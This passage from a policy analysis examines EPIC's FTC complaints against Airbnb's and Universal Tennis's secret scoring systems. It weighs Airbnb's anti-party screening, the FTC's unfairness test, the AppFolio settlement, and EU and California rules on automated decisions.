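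EPIC also alleged that Airbnb failed to give people copies of their "investigative consumer report". This claim is weak even if Airbnb is a consumer reporting agency, because the act defines such a report as one based on personal interviews with a person's neighbors, friends or associates, and software that reads web pages doesn't conduct interviews.

The legal boundary looks arbitrary in Trooly's case. Trooly stated that it "operates as a consumer reporting agency" and complied with the FCRA, in a description reproduced by the business directory Serchen (*Trooly*). That made sense while it sold ratings to other businesses. Once Airbnb owned the technology, it could in principle score the same guest in the same way without a third party, and the guest would lose the right to see the file.

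Airbnb's criminal background checks, by contrast, are sharply less secret. Vice reported that an outside company, Inflection, has done them since 2016, and a larger company, Checkr, bought Inflection in 2022. The consumer lawyer Mark Mailman told CBS News that the FCRA lets people see such a report and requires companies to notify them when they use it against them. These rights do not guarantee a sensible result. NZ Herald described a user whom Airbnb banned over two misdemeanors from 2013, for letting her dog off its leash and failing to register it. She knew the reason for the ban when she appealed, but Airbnb rejected the appeal.

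### The "anti-party" system

On August 16, 2022, Airbnb announced software for the United States and Canada that would block bookings likely to lead to parties. Two days later, EPIC sent the FTC a letter, EPIC's *Supplemental information concerning In re Airbnb complaint* (2022). This time it did not have to rely on a patent, because Airbnb had named some of the factors:

- the guest's history of positive reviews, or lack of them
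- how long the guest had been on Airbnb
- the length of the trip
- the distance between the guest and the listing
- whether the booking was for a weekend or a weekday

It left "many others" unnamed. A guest the system blocked from renting an entire home could still book a private room or a hotel.

EPIC argued that the distance factor could become "digital redlining" by keeping people from largely minority neighborhoods out of homes in particular places. It also objected to scoring guests on weekdays and trip length. People on low incomes may be unable to travel midweek because of work or childcare, or to afford several nights, so a system that rates guests as more trustworthy for long midweek stays would favor richer guests.

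EPIC's argument about age relied on an older rule, under which Airbnb had since 2020 restricted local bookings by guests under 25 without positive reviews. Airbnb called the new system a "more robust and sophisticated" version of that rule. EPIC suggested that this might discriminate against parents of children under 18, whom the Fair Housing Act protects. Some parents are under 25, but the link is weak, and a law about residences probably does not cover a two-night holiday rental. The income and distance arguments are more serious, although only Airbnb has the booking data needed to test them.

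EPIC called the new system "closely analogous" to the one in its first complaint, if not an extension of it. The factors Airbnb named do not support this very well, because they describe the booking and the guest's history on the platform, and none of them is a personality trait or a friend's score. EPIC also told the FTC that its 2020 complaint had "established" violations of the law, when it had only alleged them.

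EPIC asked the FTC to investigate and to make Airbnb publish complete information about the factors and logic of systems that score guests' trustworthiness. It also wanted Airbnb to use these systems only after their accuracy and effect on civil rights had been independently tested and the results published.

Airbnb defended the new system as fairer than the old one. It expected "less of a blunt impact" on guests who were not planning a party, according to CNN's *Airbnb rolls out ‘anti-party technology’ to help enforce its global ban* (2022). That is plausible, because a system that considers several factors can approve a 23-year-old whom a simple age rule would reject. Airbnb also reported a 35 percent fall in unauthorized parties where it had tested the software in Australia, though it acknowledged that "no system is perfect", according to FOX Business' *Airbnb launches 'anti-party technology'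 to help hosts prevent risky bookings*. The Australian test began in October 2021, while the pandemic was still changing how people traveled and socialized, so the software may not have caused the whole fall.

Airbnb still runs the system, screening bookings all year and tightening the rules on certain holidays. In 2025, Airbnb's *Cracking down on summer holiday parties with anti-party technology* named the type of listing, the length of the stay, the distance and whether the booking was last-minute as factors. Its announcement for Halloween 2026, *Cracking down on parties this Halloween weekend*, mentions only "a number of factors". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Airbnb tightened the rules for Memorial Day in 2026 without giving the exact dates and times.

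Airbnb is more open about how many people it stops from booking entire homes. The table combines those two announcements with Airbnb's *Rolling out our anti-party system for Memorial Day weekend* and *Our anti-party system returns for July 4 weekend*, and UrbanTurf's *Airbnb To Roll Out Anti-Party System For Halloween*.

| Holiday | People stopped in 2024 | People stopped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Day and July 4 weekends, US | About 51,000 | About 31,000 |
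| Halloween weekend, US | About 38,000 | More than 23,500 |
| Halloween weekend, Canada | About 6,300 | Nearly 3,000 |

The declines could mean that Airbnb made the system more selective or that fewer people attempted risky bookings. We also can't tell from the totals how many of these people would have held a party. In 2025 about 6 in 10,000 US reservations led to a report of a party. If the rate without screening were ten times higher, at 60 in 10,000, a system that caught 90 percent of those bookings and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would stop 54 parties and about 99 ordinary stays for every 10,000 bookings, so most of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong.

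Airbnb's real error rates may be better or worse. Outsiders can check tennis ratings against match results, since matches go ahead whatever the ratings predict, but they cannot check Airbnb's predictions about blocked guests because those stays never happen. Airbnb could estimate the errors by letting a small random sample of flagged bookings go ahead, though some hosts would then have parties in their homes that the system could have prevented.

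## Whether secrecy alone is an unfair practice, and how the FTC responded

In August 2018 EPIC told the FTC that "secret algorithms are unfair and deceptive", and both complaints depend on some version of that claim. The unfairness test in Section 5 does not mention secrecy, so EPIC had to show that hiding a scoring method causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

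#REPRESENT, a project of the Californian non-profit Consumer Education Foundation, sent the FTC a complaint in June 2019, between EPIC's two. *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019) is about scores that retailers, landlords and employers get from data analytics firms, and it lists five things that these firms conceal. Universal Tennis and Airbnb conceal different things, and neither conceals all five.

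| What a company can hide | Universal Tennis | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| That the score exists | Public | Public |
| The kinds of data | Public | A few named, most not |
| Where the data comes from | Mostly public | Mostly undisclosed |
| The calculation | Outline public, weights secret | Secret |
| The person's own score | Public | Secret |

### The injury

A player can lose a college place, or a guest a booking, because of a low score, but secrecy is not always the cause. Suppose a coach passes over a recruit because her rating is 6.40. If that rating is correct, she would have lost the place even if Universal Tennis had published every weight. If it should have been 6.90, seeing the weights might have helped her find the mistake in time. Secrecy therefore injures people mainly by keeping them from correcting errors, and EPIC had very little evidence of errors at either company.

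#REPRESENT tried to fill the same gap by comparing secret scores with credit scores. It cited an FTC study from 2013 in which one in four consumers found errors in their credit reports that might affect their scores. If errors are that common in files that people can inspect, it argued, they are probably common in files that nobody can. This is a reasonable guess about a score built from web searches, as in the patent Airbnb acquired. It is a poorer guess about the UTR, which comes from match results that players can see and correct. In the same study, 5 percent of consumers had errors that could have led to worse terms on a loan, so most of the errors probably did little damage. But 5 percent of Airbnb's guests would still be a lot of people.

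Bias is harder for individuals to find. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described a health score that rated Black patients as lower risk than white patients with the same needs, and so predicted they had less need for a care program. GAO's example suggests that a patient who saw only her own score could not have noticed this error, because it appears only when someone compares groups. EPIC's worry about bias at Airbnb therefore supports independent testing more than it supports showing guests their scores.

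The size of the injury also differs. A college scholarship can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. A guest whom Airbnb stops from booking a house for a weekend loses much less. Kelley Drye, in its summary of EPIC's complaint, identified the alleged injury as the denial of short-term rentals. A permanent ban is more serious, especially for someone who bought a house to rent it out.

### Whether people can avoid it

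Secrecy matters most to this part of the test. The FTC explained why in its *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026), which addresses retailers that use a shopper's personal data to set the price she sees. Under the proposal, the injury is the higher price, and concealment stops the shopper from avoiding it. A shopper who does not know about the practice cannot change the behavior that raised her price, dispute wrong information about her or prevent its collection. She also has no reason to try another store.

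A tennis player is in a better position than that shopper. She knows her rating and that winning more games than expected will raise it, and she can report a missing match. But she cannot contest the weights or, according to EPIC, opt out. She could stop entering tournaments, but that would end the college career she was trying to protect, so it is hardly a reasonable way to avoid a bad rating.

An Airbnb guest knows far less about her score, but if Airbnb blocks her booking, she can usually reserve a hotel room or use another rental site within minutes. Airbnb could therefore argue that its guests have a real choice. EPIC had a stronger argument on this point against HireVue, because job applicants had to accept its screening or give up on the job.

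That answer works less well for people Airbnb has banned. Marc Cheong, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, told The New Daily that the main problem was that they might be unable to appeal. Booking a hotel instead doesn't replace the income a host loses with her account. If the ban was based on wrong information and she doesn't know what it was, she can't correct it, and she has a fairly good claim that the injury was unavoidable.

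### The case for keeping a method secret

Scoring benefits other people by giving players closer matches and hosts fewer parties. But in its reasoning about prices, the FTC separates the benefits of a practice from the benefits of hiding it. It says retailers may achieve any benefits of personalized pricing "without concealing the fact and nature" of it. By the same reasoning, Universal Tennis and Airbnb would need to identify a benefit of the secrecy itself.

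Airbnb can argue that disclosing its rules would help guests evade them. Suppose it blocked every whole-house booking made within two days of arrival by a guest who lived less than 15 miles away. If it published that rule, someone planning a party would book three days ahead. The FTC wants shoppers to be able to change their behavior to avoid a higher price, since doing so harms nobody except perhaps the retailer. But a guest who gets around Airbnb's rule may wreck a stranger's house, so the FTC's argument for disclosing how a price was set does not fully apply to a safety score.

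Universal Tennis would have to rely more on the cost of developing its method. That argument is somewhat persuasive because a company that cannot keep the results of its work has less reason to improve them, and benefits to competition count under the unfairness test.

EPIC's best reply is that a company can explain a score and let others test it without publishing source code. In its 2022 *Supplemental Letter*, EPIC asked for independent tests of Airbnb's systems. The published results would show how often Airbnb wrongly blocked guests and whether it did so more in some neighborhoods. Those results would hardly help someone planning a party. Airbnb could also safely name factors that are hard to fake, such as a long record of good reviews, and has already named some of them.

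EPIC weakened this reply by asking for "complete information" about the factors and logic, which would presumably include the cutoffs a dishonest guest would want to know. Airbnb could address the concern about error and bias while disclosing much less, by publishing test results and telling each rejected guest the main reasons.

Outsiders have continued to test the UTR without its code. *An updated assessment of the predictive accuracy of World Tennis Number* (Kiely, Mayew and Mayew, 2025) compared the UTR with the revised version of that rival rating over 4,174 matches, many between players aged 14 and under. EPIC's request that Universal Tennis publish the whole algorithm therefore went further than checking accuracy required.

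On the evidence EPIC had, secrecy alone does not seem to be an unfair practice. A secret score can meet the unfairness test if it has serious consequences, is likely to be wrong for some people and leaves them no way to find out or object. Airbnb's bans come closest to meeting it. A blocked weekend booking is probably too minor and too easy to replace to qualify, and the UTR is too open for EPIC's broadest claim to succeed.

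### The limit on public policy

In its Airbnb complaint, EPIC also argued that secret scoring violated public policy as set out in the OECD AI Principles. This argument is of limited help to EPIC because the FTC Act's unfairness test, 15 U.S.C. 45(n), lets the FTC treat public policy as evidence but not as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

Although the United States endorsed the OECD principles, they can strengthen the Airbnb complaint only if the complaint's other evidence is enough to show substantial injury. That evidence consists of Airbnb's statement that it scores every reservation, a patent that Airbnb denies using, and the risk of bias found in other companies' software.

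The Universal Guidelines for AI are even weaker evidence, because a civil-society coalition wrote them and they bind no government. EPIC still listed them beside the OECD principles as established public policies in its 2022 letter. Their many endorsements from experts and organizations make them a respectable statement of what the law should be, but not the policy of the United States.

EPIC might have done better by relying on a different policy. In its proposal on pricing, the FTC cited the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) and state insurance laws, which require companies to explain certain decisions against consumers. It used these laws to support its case about ordinary retailers, even though they mostly do not cover those retailers. EPIC could similarly have argued that even if the FCRA did not apply to Airbnb, Congress had already decided that people should be able to see and correct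 information used to judge them. Airbnb would answer that Congress deliberately limited those rights to reports supplied to third parties, but both sides would then be arguing about a policy that Congress had enacted.

### What the FTC did

The FTC has taken no known public action on either complaint, and there is no known closing letter or released investigation record. In 2022, EPIC was still urging the agency to investigate the Airbnb system from its 2020 complaint. The entries from December 2025 to September 2026 on EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission* page don't mention any action either, though EPIC would have good reason to announce one. The FTC may still have opened an inquiry, since its investigations are generally nonpublic.

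The FTC held a seminar on new kinds of consumer scores in March 2014, before either complaint, but according to #REPRESENT, it took no action afterwards.

On February 3, 2020, about three weeks before the Airbnb complaint, EPIC also petitioned the FTC to issue general rules on the commercial use of AI. It wanted the agency to enforce the OECD principles, the Universal Guidelines and new White House guidance on AI. MeriTalk reported that EPIC called the injuries from commercial AI "substantial and frequently unavoidable" in the petition.

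A rule would have suited EPIC's argument better than a case against one company, because the FTC could have used it to require every business to explain its scores. But the agency can begin such a rulemaking only if it has reason to believe that the unfair or deceptive practices are "prevalent". As evidence, EPIC cited a Gartner study in which 37 percent of businesses used some form of AI and a survey in which 68 percent of the public found automated consumer scoring unacceptable. Neither figure measures how many businesses were treating consumers unfairly, which is what the law requires the FTC to consider.

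Two months later the FTC published advice for businesses, *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* (Smith, 2020). Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told companies that assign risk scores to consumers to disclose the key factors behind a score in order of importance. On its face, this advice covered Airbnb, which had said that it scored every reservation for risk. If Airbnb had followed it, a rejected guest would have learned the main reasons.

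The FTC's advice was narrower than it seemed. *US FTC Publishes Guidance on Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, an article by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, traced the line about risk scores to the notices that the FCRA requires for credit scores, which list four key factors. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC offers advice on use of artificial intelligence and algorithms* (2020) also treated it as an FCRA duty. Smith warned that a vendor supplying information for automated decisions about credit, jobs or housing might be a consumer reporting agency, but he was describing a third party. A company that scores its own customers could read the post and conclude that it had no new obligation.

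The FTC has since deleted much of its advice on AI. In March 2025 it removed four years of business guidance from Lina Khan's time as chair, according to Common Dreams. Smith's post predates that period, so the removal does not show that the FTC withdrew it. Whether it did makes little practical difference to the companies, because publishing or deleting a blog post cannot change their legal duties, including any under the FCRA.

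The FTC moved closer to what EPIC's petition sought on August 11, 2022, when it issued an advance notice about a possible rule on commercial surveillance and data security. Agencies use such notices to ask questions before they propose the text of a rule. The subjects of this one included algorithmic errors, discrimination, and exaggerated claims about the reliability of algorithms. A week later, EPIC told the FTC that its concerns about Airbnb were "at the core" of the notice.

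No rule is known to have followed. The FTC's 2025 agenda listed current rulemakings likely to affect small businesses, and commercial surveillance was not among them. A rule on how businesses use personal data would almost certainly affect small ones, so the FTC had probably stopped work on one, though the agenda does not show a formal withdrawal.

By then the FTC was also less willing to try new theories against AI companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* describes how the FTC reversed a 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and began reviewing past enforcement for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". A claim that every secret algorithm is unfair would clearly be open to that objection.

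The FTC's 2026 proposal on pricing shows that the agency will still object to concealment when it can identify a cost in dollars. The proposal, which would not be binding, would have retailers disclose that a price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data used, but not the formula. One of its examples is a hotel that charges a guest more because data suggests she is traveling to a funeral. The proposal concerns only prices, so it would not cover a hotel or rental site that used the same data to refuse her booking.

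EPIC thought the proposal did too little. In September 2026 EPIC and four other groups argued that disclosure "does not lower the price charged" and does not give consumers a realistic way to act on what they learn. They asked the FTC to consider banning the practice. The objection is a good one, and it partly applies to EPIC's own earlier request about tennis, because a recruit who could read the UTR formula would still need someone to correct her rating and a coach willing to reconsider her.

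### AppFolio, where the FTC did act

In December 2020, ten months after the Airbnb complaint, the FTC settled with AppFolio, which supplied background reports on prospective tenants. According to EPIC's *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020), AppFolio violated the FCRA by putting inaccurate information in the reports, which directly led landlords to turn away qualified tenants. The company agreed to pay $4.25 million, comply with the act and send the FTC regular paperwork.

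EPIC mentioned its Airbnb complaint in the same announcement, and in both cases software helped decide who could rent a place to stay. But AppFolio supplied its reports to landlords, which made the FCRA much easier to apply, whereas Airbnb seems to keep its scores to itself. The FTC also had documented errors and people who had lost homes because of them. It did not need to decide whether AppFolio's method was too secret, because sending landlords false information could break the law even if AppFolio had published its code.

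Like AppFolio, and unlike Airbnb, Universal Tennis gives information about people to third parties, in its case ratings that college coaches see. EPIC was probably wise not to invoke the FCRA against it. The act mainly covers credit, insurance, employment and similar transactions, and a coach choosing players for a college team does not fit easily among them.

Even the AppFolio settlement was too weak for Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who dissented because it gave no money to the tenants. He also wanted the FTC to refer possible housing discrimination to the Justice Department.

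### Other ways to challenge a score

In 2022, GAO recommended that Congress consider new protections for people who are given consumer scores, including rights to view and correct the data. Congress has not passed a general law of this kind. Courts and regulators elsewhere have provided some narrower protections.

In 2024, EPIC sued RentGrow, a tenant-screening firm, under the District of Columbia's consumer protection statute. The statute allows non-profits to sue on behalf of consumers, so EPIC does not have to wait for the FTC. It also prohibits unfair or deceptive practices whether or not they have harmed anyone, which would remove one of EPIC's main difficulties. EPIC could in principle use the statute for tennis players or Airbnb guests in Washington, but it would still have to persuade a judge that keeping a formula secret is unfair. A victory over RentGrow would not settle that question,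 because RentGrow, like AppFolio, screens people for landlords.

European law gives individuals a more direct right. In case C-203/22, an Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

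This right applies to automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A European guest might well qualify if Airbnb's software banned them from the platform, but might not if they lost only a weekend booking. A tennis player would have more trouble qualifying because coaches, not Universal Tennis, make the decision about her. But the same court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as the decision if others rely on it heavily, so she would need to prove that coaches treat the UTR as more than one factor among several.

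California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about the system, explain its logic and result on request, and in many cases let them opt out. The rules cover decisions about housing, education, jobs, lending and health care that a business makes with little or no human involvement. They don't cover a coach who looks at a rating and then watches the player, and a weekend rental may not count as housing. Even where the rules apply, a business can withhold trade secrets and details that would help people get around its fraud and safety checks. Universal Tennis and Airbnb would most likely give these reasons for secrecy.
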